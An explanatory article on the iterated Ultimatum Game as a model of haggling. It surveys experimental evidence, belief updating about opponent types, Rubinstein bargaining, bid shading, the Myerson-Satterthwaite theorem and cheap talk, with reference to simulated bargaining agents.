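# Haggling as a repeated game between artificial agents, and what it implies for AI that bargains for people

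## What is the iterated Ultimatum Game?

The Ultimatum Game is a two-player bargaining game. The sender proposes how to split a sum of money, and the receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The economists Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced the game in 1982, and it is now one of the most heavily studied games in experimental economics, where the players are usually called the "proposer" and the "responder". In the iterated version, the same two players play repeated rounds in the same roles, with a new sum each time. Researchers who build artificial agents use this version as a small model of haggling, since a proposed split works something like a quoted price.

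### A single round

Suppose the sender can divide a sum of 1 in steps of 0.1. If the sender offers *a* and the receiver accepts, the receiver gets *a* and the sender keeps 1 − *a*.

Economists use backward induction to work out what a receiver who cares only about its own money should do. They start with the last decision in the game, find the best choice there, then move to the decision before it, treating the later choice as known. The receiver decides last. If it is offered 0.1, it gets 0.1 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so it accepts, and the same reasoning applies to every positive offer. If it is offered 0, it gets nothing either way, and we assume it refuses. A sender who foresees this offers 0.1 and keeps 0.9, because the receiver will accept 0.1 and offering more would only reduce the sender's share.

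That outcome is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan is the best one available at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player could gain by changing its own plan while the other player's plan stays the same, and the Ultimatum Game has many Nash equilibria. Schank and Miller (2026) point out in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* that one of them pairs a sender who offers half with a receiver who rejects anything less. Backward induction rules this pair out because the receiver's threat is not credible. A selfish receiver who was actually offered 0.3 would take it.

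The threat would work if the receiver could commit to refusing beforehand. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) traces that idea to Thomas Schelling's work of 1956. In its experiment, receivers who were able to make this commitment used it, though less aggressively than theory predicts.

### How people play it

People do not play the selfish solution. Schank and Miller summarise several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier experiments. Senders offer 41.5 per cent of the sum on average, and the most common offer is an even split. Fewer than 4 per cent of offers are at a tenth of the sum or below, although under backward induction all of them would be. Receivers refuse about 16 per cent of offers, and the smallest share they would accept averages 27.1 per cent, so the typical sender offers much more than the typical receiver requires. *Cultural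 Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004), an older meta-analysis of 75 results, found almost the same averages. It also found that with larger sums senders offer a smaller share and receivers refuse less often.

Receivers refuse low offers much more often than high ones. According to Zhang (2013), in *Social Learning in the Ultimatum Game*, receivers usually accept more than 40 per cent, and about half of them refuse offers below 30 per cent. Schank and Miller describe the decline in refusals as roughly a straight line, from very frequent refusal of the lowest offers to almost none at half. If a sender offered a share *a* of the total, up to half, and the line were exact, the offer would be accepted with probability 2*a* and the sender could expect 2*a*(1 − *a*). That is 0.18 for an offer of 0.1, 0.42 for an offer of 0.3, and 0.5 for an even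 split, so even a purely selfish sender would do best by offering half.

Generous offers may therefore reflect prudence more than kindness. The dictator game can help separate the two motives because the receiver has no power to refuse. Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues, in *Social preferences across different populations*, compare 96 results from the Ultimatum Game with 144 from the dictator game. In the conference version of the paper, the average offer is 41.5 per cent when the receiver can refuse and 25.3 per cent when it cannot. About 16 percentage points of the offer therefore seem meant to avoid refusal, and the rest looks more like fairness. The proportions vary by country, though. For the most developed economies, the statistical model predicts offers of 38.3 per cent with the power to refuse and 20.6 per cent without it. For the least developed, it predicts 42.5 and 36.5 per cent,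 a difference that could be due to chance.

The receiver's behavior is harder to explain as prudence, because someone who turns down a fifth of the money from a stranger they will never meet again gets nothing later in return. The usual explanation is that people care how their payoff compares with the other player's, so a low offer can feel worse than nothing. Zhang also raises the possibility that people refuse in order to punish selfish offers, which can discourage such offers in later rounds, but this only applies when the game is repeated.

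### Twelve rounds

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024), a simulation study of artificial agents that deceive one another, uses a game of 12 rounds. In each round the sender receives a new sum of 1 and offers the receiver an amount from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The receiver accepts or refuses, and the next round begins with the same players in the same roles. The players remember what each of them did in earlier rounds, but no money carries over.

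Suppose the sender opens with 0.1. A receiver who accepts 0.1 in all 12 rounds ends with 1.2, while the sender collects 10.8. A receiver who refuses the first offer gives up 0.1, but if the refusal raises every later offer to 0.5, the receiver gains an extra 0.4 in each of the 11 remaining rounds, or 4.4 altogether, and finishes with 5.5. Because the possible gain is so much larger than the loss, refusing is worth trying whenever its chance of success is above about 2.3 per cent. Even a receiver who had to refuse nine times in a row before getting 0.5 in each of the last three rounds would finish with 1.5, more than the 1.2 from always accepting.

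In general, let *p* be the chance that refusing an offer of *a* in round *t* raises all later offers to *b*, and suppose that otherwise they stay at *a*. The refusal pays when

*p* (*b* − *a*)(12 − *t*) > *a*.

A receiver who refuses a low offer gives up little, and refusing early leaves more rounds in which to benefit from better offers. If the receiver refuses 0.4 in the hope of 0.5, then even if later offers were certain to rise to 0.5, it would need four more rounds to break even. In round 12, no later rounds remain, so the left-hand side is zero and refusing can't increase the receiver's total.

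Each time the receiver turns down 0.1, the sender loses 0.9, nine times as much as the receiver. But the sender gives up 4.4 if it raises its offer from 0.1 to 0.5 for 11 rounds. Each player would therefore like the other to yield first. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive game because the players share an interest in avoiding refusals, each of which wastes a full unit they could have split, but have opposed interests over the split itself. In a zero-sum game, the players' interests are entirely opposed, because whatever one gains the other loses.

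All of this assumes that refusals raise later offers. In *Beliefs and social behavior in a multi-period ultimatum game*, Azar, Lahav and Voslinsky (2015) had 34 senders play five rounds each, with a randomly drawn receiver every time. Senders whose offer had been accepted offered less in the next round, by 3 to 8 per cent of the sum on average. Those whose offer had been refused offered more, by 5 to 16 per cent. Some of that increase would happen anyway, because receivers mostly refuse low offers, and low offers have more room to rise. Once Azar and colleagues controlled for the size of the previous offer, the effect of a refusal shrank to about 6 per cent of the sum, and with so few senders that could be chance (*p* = 0.10). The senders' stated beliefs about the least a receiver would accept did not rise after a refusal, even though their offers did. Because partners changed, the receiver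 who gave up money by refusing was usually not the one who got the higher offer, whereas with a fixed partner it would be the same person.

### The problem of the last round

If two selfish players know when the game ends, the receiver has no reason to refuse a low offer. In round 12, the last, refusing can't raise later offers, so the players act as they would in a single-round game. The sender offers 0.1 and the receiver accepts, whatever happened earlier. Both players know this in round 11, where the receiver would lose 0.1 by refusing and change nothing in round 12. The receiver therefore accepts in round 11 too, and the sender, foreseeing this, offers 0.1. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the receiver ends with 1.2 out of a possible 12. Zhang points out that refusal, however useful it looks as a punishment, contradicts the equilibrium analysis even when the game repeats.

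The argument works only if both players know which round is the last, since otherwise they have no known final round to reason back from. Each must also be certain that the other is selfish, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on, which is a strong assumption to make about a stranger.

### Types and beliefs

A bargainer normally knows things about itself that the other side cannot see, such as the least it would accept. Game theorists call this private information, taken together, the player's type. The other player has to infer the type from behaviour, and the standard method is Bayes' rule. The new probability of a type is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance that a player of that type would have behaved as this one did.

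Say a sender thinks one receiver in five is stubborn and always refuses less than 0.5. The other four are easy, and refuse an offer of 0.1 only one time in ten, by mistake. The sender offers 0.1 and the receiver refuses. A stubborn receiver always refuses this offer, so the stubborn type gets a weight of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while the easy type gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability that this receiver is stubborn is now 0.2 ÷ 0.28, or about 71 per cent, up from 20 per cent. Before the refusal, an offer of 0.1 was worth about 0.65 to the sender on average, more than the certain 0.5 from an even split. After the refusal, another offer of 0.1 is worth only about 0.23, so the sender does better to offer half.

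This is also true in round 12, so the backward induction fails there. The last offer now depends on what the sender believes about the receiver, and that belief depends on what the receiver did in round 11. Refusing in round 11 can therefore change the last offer, which gives a selfish receiver a reason to act stubborn.

The sender can work that out too, so a refusal becomes weaker evidence of stubbornness. If easy receivers refused half the time, the same refusal would raise the probability of stubbornness only to 33 per cent, and if they always refused, it would stay at 20 per cent. In 1982, David Kreps and colleagues worked out what such reasoning leads players to do in a different game, the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose each round whether to cooperate. In Chakraborty's (2023) account of their theory, every player is selfish but none can be sure that its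 partner is, so each keeps up a cooperative reputation for as long as that is profitable.

Receivers can infer a sender's type by the same method. The receiver that Alon and colleagues simulated meets three types of sender. One chooses at random among eleven equally likely offers. The other two won't accept a gain below a threshold, which is 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. They open close to 0 and raise the offer after each refusal until the receiver accepts or they reach their threshold. A very low opening offer is much more likely to come from a threshold sender than from a random one, so the receiver's belief quickly shifts towards a threshold sender and it starts refusing. It keeps refusing until the offers stop rising or too few rounds remain to make holding out worthwhile. The refusals raise the offers, and the point at which the offers stop rising reveals the sender's threshold.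 The receiver accepts any offer from a random sender, since refusing can't affect the next one. It refuses only to maximise its own total, not out of a sense of fairness.

It is hard to tell how far people reason like this, because few experiments keep the same pair together. *Social preferences across different populations* leaves such experiments out to avoid the effects of reputation. When partners change, receivers do not learn the selfish solution with practice. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled seven papers and found that experienced receivers accept high offers more often and refuse low ones more often. Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013), in *Learning (not) to yield*, ran 100 rounds with changing partners. Offers averaged 4.97 points out of 10, and players became more tolerant of unequal splits only very briefly at the end.

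*Reputations and Fairness in Bargaining* (Slembeck, 1999) found that people played more competitively and refused more offers when they faced the same opponent throughout. It also found a significant number of "tough" players alongside the "fair" ones seen in earlier experiments. Avrahami and colleagues suggest this happens because both players hold firm in the early rounds, hoping for better terms later, and neither gets paid until one gives way.

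## Why is this game taken as a model of haggling, and where does the likeness end?

### From a price to a split

Suppose a seller would let a used car go for 800 and a buyer would pay up to 1,000. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices at which each would still rather trade than walk away, and the 200 between them is the surplus. If the seller asks 940, the buyer stands to gain 60 and the seller 140, so the asking price amounts to an offer of 0.3 to the buyer. In general, a price *P* offers the buyer a share

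*a* = (1,000 − *P*) ÷ 200.

A step of 0.1 in the game changes the price by 20, so an even split gives a price of 900 and the lowest positive offer gives 980. If the buyer walks away, the seller keeps the car, the buyer keeps the money and neither gains anything, just as after a refusal in the game. The buyer can be the sender instead. In *Ultimatum Game*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, a seller values a car at $5,000 and a buyer values it at $8,000. A buyer who refuses to go above $5,300 is offering $300 of the $3,000 surplus, the same share as $1 out of $10.

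The game also keeps the mixed motives of haggling: both sides gain from a deal, each wants the larger share of the gain, and both lose out if an offer is refused. Its players can learn from each answer, much as traders do. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates threshold senders that raise their offer after a refusal and lower it after an acceptance, choosing the next offer between the last one refused and the last one accepted. If a buyer refuses one car at 960 and later buys a similar one at 880, a seller using this rule would ask between 880 and 960 for the third.

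Fabiansson and Denson (2012), in *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining*, use a single round to represent only the final stage of a negotiation, when a recruiter makes a last salary offer or a car salesperson names a last price.

The arithmetic uses both reservation prices, but a buyer who hears 940 knows only that the deal is worth 60 to them, not whether the seller would make 140 or 5. In the game, both players see the whole sum. The difference matters for fairness because it's hard to resent a small share when you don't know the total. Azar and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, report that receivers who don't know the size of the sum accept smaller amounts, and that senders offer less when they know the receiver lacks this information. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2025), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, designed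 an experiment that contains the Ultimatum Game as a special case, and found that fairness affected outcomes less when players had less information. The refusal rates from ordinary Ultimatum Games therefore probably overstate how often a haggler would turn down a profitable price because it seemed unfair.

### Successive deals and successive offers

"Repeated bargaining" can mean that two parties make one deal after another, or that they trade several offers over one item. The iterated game directly models successive deals. A wholesaler and a shop that agree a price for each month's delivery are in much the same position as the game's two players. If they fail to agree one month, they lose that month's gain, but they can bargain over a new one the next month. *Repeated bargaining* (Rachmilevitch, 2017) gives the examples of firms and unions that periodically renegotiate wages and conditions,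 and of government officials who bargain repeatedly over policy.

In the 12-round game, a refusal in round 1 destroys a twelfth of everything the players could share. But in haggling over a single car, the buyer can refuse a price of 940, and the car and the surplus of 200 are still there a minute later.

Accepting an offer also has different consequences in the iterated game than in a single sale. When a receiver in the game accepts 0.3, the sender learns that 0.3 was enough and may try 0.2 in the next round, so the receiver has a reason to reject offers it would otherwise accept. A buyer who accepts a price of 940 for a car ends the negotiation, and the seller can't use what it has learned unless the two trade again. Results about receivers who hide their willingness to accept therefore apply much better to a supplier and its regular customer than to strangers trading a single car.

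*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), a study of language-model agents, uses a version of the game that is closer to haggling over one item. The players bargain over a single stake, and the game ends as soon as the receiver accepts. Each refusal only uses up one of a limited number of rounds, and if the rounds run out, both players get nothing.

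Some disputes over a single issue fit the iterated game fairly well, because delay steadily destroys the surplus. During a strike, the two sides lose a week's output for each week they fail to settle. But a wage settlement normally lasts a year or more, while the players in the game would have to bargain again the following week.

### Rubinstein's alternating offers

The main rival model of haggling comes from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982). Two players divide a sum of 1. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes its own proposal in the next round. They can go on like this indefinitely, but a gain of 1 in the next round is worth only *d* now, where *d*, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, remarks that the game looks repeated but formally isn't, since the players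 only ever divide one sum.

Let *x* be the share that a proposer keeps. A player who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and can keep *x* then, which is worth *dx* now. The current proposer has to offer *dx* to get agreement, and has no reason to offer more. So

*x* = 1 − *dx*, and therefore *x* = 1/(1 + *d*).

If *d* is 0.9, the first proposer keeps 1/1.9, or about 0.526, and the other player gets 0.474. The other player wouldn't gain by refusing, because the 0.526 they could keep by proposing one round later is worth 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474 today. In the car example, a seller who speaks first asks about 905, and a buyer who speaks first offers about 895. As *d* approaches 1, both prices approach 900.

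Ray proves this result without assuming, as the derivation above does, that every proposer keeps the same share. Let *M* be the largest share a proposer could keep in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and *m* the smallest. A proposer never needs to offer more than *dM*, so *m* ≥ 1 − *dM*. An offer below *dm* is never accepted, so *M* ≤ 1 − *dm*. Substituting each inequality into the other gives *m* ≥ 1/(1 + *d*) and *M* ≤ 1/(1 + *d*), so 1/(1 + *d*) is the only share a proposer can keep in equilibrium.

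Patience matters more than proposing first. When the players have different discount factors, the first proposer keeps a share of (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂). A seller who proposes first with a discount factor of 0.9, facing a buyer with 0.8, keeps about 0.71 and can ask 943. Rubinstein also found that if each round instead costs each player a fixed amount, a first proposer with the lower cost takes everything. One with the higher cost keeps only an amount equal to the other player's cost.

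The Ultimatum Game is what remains if there is only one round. Refusing then brings no chance to propose, so the first proposer keeps everything, or everything but the smallest unit. Falk, in *Bargaining experiments*, describes a version with a second round, in which a player who refuses gets to make a counterproposal. That player could keep the whole sum in round two, which is worth 0.9 now, so the first proposer keeps only 0.1. With *n* rounds, the first proposer's share is

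(1 − (−*d*)ⁿ) ÷ (1 + *d*).

For *d* = 0.9 this gives 1, 0.1, 0.91 and 0.18 for one to four rounds. Making the last proposal is an advantage, but the advantage shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and the values approach 0.526.

Even when the Ultimatum Game is played 12 times, backward induction gives the receiver only 0.1 each time, compared with 0.474 under alternating offers, because the receiver can never propose. Suppose the two bargain over one item with no deadline, but only the sender makes offers. If the receiver expects to get *r* by waiting, it will accept *dr* now, so the sender offers *dr*. The same is true in every round, so *r* = *dr*, which is only possible if *r* is zero, however patient the receiver is. Any power the receiver has in the iterated game must therefore come from the sender's uncertainty about which offers the receiver will refuse.

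Rubinstein's model is also an imperfect picture of haggling, because the players know each other's discount factors and agree on the first offer, so they never haggle. In the iterated game with hidden types, refusals do happen, because the players have something to find out. This makes it more useful than Rubinstein's model for studying deception.

The 1/(1 + *d*) result also depends on the details of the model. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' payoffs during a disagreement depend on how they behave. Sufficiently patient players can then reach several outcomes, some after a delay, even with complete information. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players visibly commit to a share before each round. When committing barely reduces a player's payoff and the horizon is very long, the two players'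 shares swap, so the first proposer gets 0.474 when *d* = 0.9. People also don't follow the theory closely. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, found that learning and fairness influenced the outcome as well as rational calculation, and that people tended to refuse inequitable offers.

Rachmilevitch's model combines successive deals with alternating offers. A new sum arrives each period, and a randomly chosen player proposes how to split it. If the other player refuses, the two bargain over that sum by Rubinstein's rules, and every new sum that arrives in the meantime is lost. When each sum is 1 and *d* is 0.9, the proposer keeps about 0.76, more than the 0.526 it would keep if there were only one sum, because refusing also delays the next deal. If the sum being divided is less than half the average, the proposer takes all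 of it.

So a continuing relationship can either strengthen or weaken the player who answers an offer. In the 12-round game, a refusal costs that player one round's money but may improve every later offer. In Rachmilevitch's equilibrium, a refusal blocks later business and can't build a reputation, because he considers only strategies that ignore the past. Real suppliers and customers may face either situation, depending on whether they can keep trading while a dispute is unresolved.

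### What the game leaves out

The game's most obvious omission is counter-offers. A buyer who hears a price of 940 can reply with 860, but a receiver in the game can only accept or refuse. This gives the sender more power than most hagglers have, so simulations may exaggerate how much a cunning sender can take from a simpler receiver. It also changes how fast the players learn about each other, because a counter-offer can inform or mislead the other player much more than a refusal can. The game can't show which of these effects is larger.

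The players can't talk, either, so they can deceive each other only through offers and refusals, and a misjudged one costs them money. A seller who can talk can falsely mention another interested buyer without paying anything. The rate of deception among simulated agents in the game is therefore a poor guide to how often bargainers lie in words.

Even facial expressions change what people accept. Murphy, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic modulation of inequality aversion in human interpersonal negotiations*, had 44 people play the receiver in an iterated game that showed them the sender's face before each offer. After each answer, a program adjusted both the expression and the amount, usually in small steps. People accepted unfair offers more readily from a happier face. In the model that best fitted their choices, which predicted about 86 per cent of them, strong expressions, whether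 positive or negative, weakened people's aversion to inequality, so they could later accept an offer they had refused. Fabiansson and Denson had 50 students give a short speech, after which some read feedback calling it boring and a waste of time. The insulted students made less fair offers to the supposed critic, and refused more of the critic's offers, than students who had received neutral feedback.

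The game partly covers outside options, because a reservation price can take them into account. *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, from CORE Econ's economics textbook, measures a person's gain from a deal against their next best alternative, which it calls the reservation option. If the buyer finds an identical car elsewhere for 930, their reservation price drops from 1,000 to 930, the surplus shrinks to 130, and they will refuse 940 however easy-going they are. Problems arise when such alternatives appear during the bargaining and the other side can't see them. An agent that has learned in the game to read a refusal as a sign of stubbornness or a high threshold could badly misjudge a customer who has simply found a cheaper seller. The receiver in the game also has no one else to deal with for 12 rounds. The likeness is therefore closest in thin markets like the one in the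 LessWrong entry, where only one person in town has a used car to sell and only one is looking to buy.

Most negotiations outside a bazaar also cover more than the price. Say a car buyer would pay 50 extra to have the car this week, and early delivery would cost the seller 10. If they add early delivery and raise the price by 30, both are 20 better off. This can't happen in the game, where the sum is always 1 and any accepted split that is better for one player is worse for the other. A receiver that hides what it wants may lose nothing in the game, but a buyer who hides their hurry may miss a deal that would suit both sides. Conclusions about the value of secrecy and the harm done by distrust are therefore the least safe to apply to negotiations over several issues.

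### How people respond when rounds repeat

Refusing works as a haggling tactic only if senders raise their offers afterwards. The senders that Azar and colleagues studied did so, but they still lowered their average offer over the five rounds, from 45.7 per cent of the sum in the first to 36.6 per cent in the last. Receivers refused 9 of 34 offers in the last round, up from 5 in the first. They adjusted their expectations by only about a sixth of the error in their previous guess, and every offer they refused was lower than they had expected. A buyer with a firm idea of the going rate may behave similarly.

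In *Humans use forward thinking to exploit social controllability*, Na, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested whether receivers notice that refusing an offer can raise later ones. In the laboratory, 48 people responded to 40 proposed splits of $20 from each of two "teams". Each offer appeared to come from a new partner, but a computer generated them all. For one team, each refusal raised the next offer by $0, $1 or $2 with equal probability, and each acceptance lowered it by $0, $1 or $2. For the other, the offers varied randomly around $5 whatever the person did. The researchers did not tell participants about this difference.

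They found it anyway, and received offers averaging $5.9 from the team they could influence and $4.8 from the other. They refused 66 per cent of middling offers, from $4 to $6, from the first team and 45 per cent from the second. For offers of $7 or more, the figures were 28 and 8 per cent. A model in which people looked two rounds ahead explained their choices better than one in which they considered only the current offer. The 1,342 people who played online showed the same forward-looking pattern. People also overestimated their influence. On average, they rated their control over the second team's offers at 44 on a scale from 0 to 100, although they had none.

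Overall, they refused about half the offers from each team. Refusing half the responsive team's offers keeps them roughly steady, since a refusal raises the next offer by $1 on average and an acceptance lowers it by the same amount. Someone who pushed the offers up towards the $9 limit and then accepted every other one would earn about $4 a round, while someone who accepted everything would soon be getting about $1. But Na and colleagues and Murphy and colleagues all programmed the offers to rise. Their experiments are good evidence that receivers will exploit a sender who gives way, but they don't show whether human senders give way.

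Receivers might also refuse more often when others can see what they do and will meet them again. Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, tested this with 192 students in groups of four, half of them senders and half receivers. Students played two rounds with one partner, learned what the others in their group had done, and then switched partners. They didn't know how many rounds there would be or when they would switch. In each round, the sender chose between two splits. One always gave the sender 8 and the receiver 2, and the other varied. Güney and Newell compared the results with those of 50 students who had played the receiver anonymously, in what they believed were single encounters with different people.

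When the sender could have offered an even split and chose 8/2, receivers refused it 52 per cent of the time in the repeated game and 60 per cent in the anonymous one, a difference that could be chance. When 8/2 was the only split available, they refused it 49 per cent of the time in the repeated game but only 14 per cent in the anonymous one, where most excused a sender who had no choice. In the repeated game, these refusals were most common when partners first met, at 74 per cent in round 1 and 62 per cent in round 3, compared with 42 and 17 per cent in the rounds that followed. Many receivers said afterwards that they wanted to warn senders not to propose such a split again. Players in the repeated game were identifiable and also expected to meet again, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these made the difference.

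The even-split result seems to conflict with Slembeck's finding that fixed opponents refused more often. This may be because Güney and Newell's senders faced a different pair of splits each round, so a refusal couldn't gradually raise the next offer, as it can when two people haggle over a price.

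## What does bargaining theory predict about lying and trust?

Suppose the buyer and seller of the used car agree to state their reservation prices and trade at the midpoint. If both are honest, the buyer says 1,000, the seller says 800 and the price is 900. If the buyer says 900 instead, the price falls to 850, and if the seller says 900 to an honest buyer, it rises to 950. Each can move the price by misstating a reservation price that the other can't see. But if the buyer says 880 and the seller says 920, there is no deal, and they lose the gain of 200 they would have shared by being honest.

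### How far to shade a bid

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, worked out how far each side's offer should depart from its true reservation price. In their game, a sealed-bid double auction, the buyer writes down a bid and the seller writes down an ask without seeing each other's figures. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they don't trade. In the standard example, the buyer's reservation price *v* and the seller's reservation price *c* are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and each player knows only its own.

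Suppose a buyer with *v* = 0.8 faces a seller who always asks exactly *c*. An honest bid of 0.8 earns the buyer 0.16 on average. A bid of *b* earns an average of 0.8*b* − 0.75*b*², which reaches its maximum of 0.213 when *b* is about 0.53. This lower bid, an example of what economists call shading, loses every trade with a seller whose *c* lies between 0.53 and 0.8, but better prices on the remaining trades more than make up for that.

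The seller has the same reason to ask for more than *c*, so we need a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. Suppose asks rise in a straight line with *c*, at a slope of 2/3, from a lowest ask of *s*. If the buyer raises a bid *b* by a tiny amount *e*, it wins extra trades with probability 3*e*/2, each worth *v* − *b*. It also pays *e*/2 more in the trades it would have made anyway, which have probability 3(*b* − *s*)/2. The best bid balances the two effects, so *v* − *b* = (*b* − *s*)/2, or

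*b* = (2*v* + *s*)/3.

By the same reasoning, the seller's best ask is (2*c* + *B*)/3, where *B* is the highest bid. The highest bid comes from a buyer with *v* = 1 and the lowest ask from a seller with *c* = 0, so *B* = (2 + *s*)/3 and *s* = *B*/3. That gives *s* = 1/4 and *B* = 3/4, and therefore

bid = (2/3)*v* + 1/12 and ask = (2/3)*c* + 1/4.

A buyer with *v* = 0.8 bids 0.617 and a seller with *c* = 0.3 asks 0.45, so they trade at 0.533. A buyer with *v* = 0.6 bids 0.483 and a seller with *c* = 0.4 asks 0.517, so they miss a deal worth 0.2. In general, they trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4.

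If every worthwhile trade took place, the two players' combined gain would average 1/6. Only pairs with a gap of 1/4 or more trade. They make up 9/32 of all pairs and their average gap is 1/2, so the actual gain averages 9/64, or 84 per cent of what is possible. Shading prevents the trades with smaller gaps, so only 56 per cent of worthwhile trades go ahead.

In this equilibrium, a seller who saw a bid of 0.617 could infer that *v* is 0.8. The shading prevents some trades but gives no one a false belief, so an agent that shades its bids is not necessarily deceiving anyone.

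### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A cleverer procedure might seem able to rescue the lost trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can rescue all of them. Their theorem applies to one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible object, under these conditions:

- Each player knows its own reservation price but not the other's, and the two prices are statistically independent.
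- Each price could lie anywhere in some interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both players care only about their average gain, so they are neutral towards risk.
- Each can stay out after learning its own reservation price, so nobody takes part expecting a loss.
- No outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the buyer and seller trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

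The theorem covers every procedure because of a result called the revelation principle. For any procedure, a mediator could ask both players for their true reservation prices and then play their equilibrium strategies for them, including any shading. A player who could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained by changing strategy in the original procedure, which is impossible in equilibrium, so honesty is an equilibrium too. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which honesty is an equilibrium.

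In the uniform example, we can calculate the subsidy needed to keep both sides honest if every worthwhile trade takes place. A buyer with reservation price *v* trades with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's price *c* is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher price, *v* + *e*, could claim to be at *v*, trade just as often and gain *ev* more on average than the real *v* buyer. Buyers will therefore be honest only if their average gain grows with *v* at a rate of *v*, which gives each buyer at least *v*²/2. Across all buyers, that averages 1/6. Sellers need another 1/6 for the same reason, for a total of 1/3, but trade generates only 1/6 on average. An outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6, which is the minimum subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate.

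The theorem still allows some negotiations to avoid waste. If everyone knows that the seller's limit is below 0.5 and the buyer's is above it, the ranges of possible limits don't overlap, so both sides will always accept a fixed price of 0.5. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which each side has only two possible limits. The seller's is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, with equal chances, and the rule "trade at 2 if both are willing" captures every worthwhile deal.

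They also show that in the uniform example no procedure produces higher average gains than the double auction's 9/64. A broker who controlled the trade and maximised its own profit would leave the traders worse off, because it would let them trade only if *v* exceeded *c* by at least 1/2, which is true of a quarter of worthwhile deals.

### Why a bare claim counts for little

Bargainers usually talk as well as naming prices. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. A buyer's claim "I can't go above 880" is an example. A buyer whose real limit is 1,000 would say it as readily as one whose limit is 880, because a seller who believed it would lower the price. A rational seller therefore learns nothing about the limit from the claim and ignores it.

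*Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) shows how this spoils even a plan that would help both sides. In its example, a buyer would pay $100, $50 or $10, with probabilities of 5, 30 and 65 per cent. The item costs the seller $40 with 40 per cent probability and nothing otherwise. Without talk, the seller always asks $50, which shuts out buyers who would pay only $10, even when the item costs the seller nothing.

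Suppose the buyer proposes a code in which "B" means it values the good at $50 and "A" means it values the good at either $100 or $10. The seller would charge $50 after B. After A, it would charge $100 if its cost was $40 and $10 if its cost was zero. If the buyer kept to the code, the seller's average profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's average gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer with a $50 value gains nothing by saying B and $24 on average by saying A. Every such buyer therefore says A, and the seller ignores the message. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that when a seller posts a price for one good, any equilibrium with talk gives both sides the same payoffs as one in which the talk conveys no information.

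Talk can carry some information when the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) gives the example of a job applicant who wants more pay but not a job that is too hard for her. If her ability is *t*, she would most like the employer to believe it is slightly higher, at *t* + *b*. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) proved that such a speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that talk can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

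Suppose ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the applicant says either "low" or "high", with the boundary at *m*. The employer then believes her ability is *m*/2 or (1 + *m*)/2 on average. An applicant exactly at the boundary must find the two equally good, so *m* + *b* lies halfway between them, and

*m* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

If *b* is 0.1, "low" means below 0.3. An applicant at 0.25 would like the employer to believe 0.35, but saying "low" leads the employer to believe 0.15 and saying "high" leads it to believe 0.65. Since 0.65 is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, she truthfully says "low". If *b* is 1/4 or more, the low range disappears and talk conveys no information.

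Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, found that the risk of negotiations never starting can limit a buyer's incentive to understate their reservation price. In their model, the two sides talk first and may then bargain seriously. A buyer who sounds uninterested gets better terms if the bargaining goes ahead, but makes that less likely to happen.

To see how this can keep talk honest, suppose a buyer who says "I'm keen" always gets the car for 900, while one who says "I'm not keen" gets it for 840 half the time and otherwise leaves without it. A buyer willing to pay up to 1,000 gains an average of 100 by saying "I'm keen" and 80 by saying "I'm not keen". A buyer with a limit of 920 gains an average of 20 by saying "I'm keen" and 40 by saying "I'm not keen". Buyers with limits above 960 do better by saying they are keen, and those with lower limits do better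 by saying they aren't, so the seller can believe them.

This doesn't conflict with Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's theorem, because there the seller alone sets the price after the talk. Talk also can't raise the gains from trade above the Myerson-Satterthwaite limit, which covers procedures that include conversation. *Ex ante efficient, ex post individually rational trade* shows that, for a large class of beliefs, traders who talk before a double auction can reach that limit.

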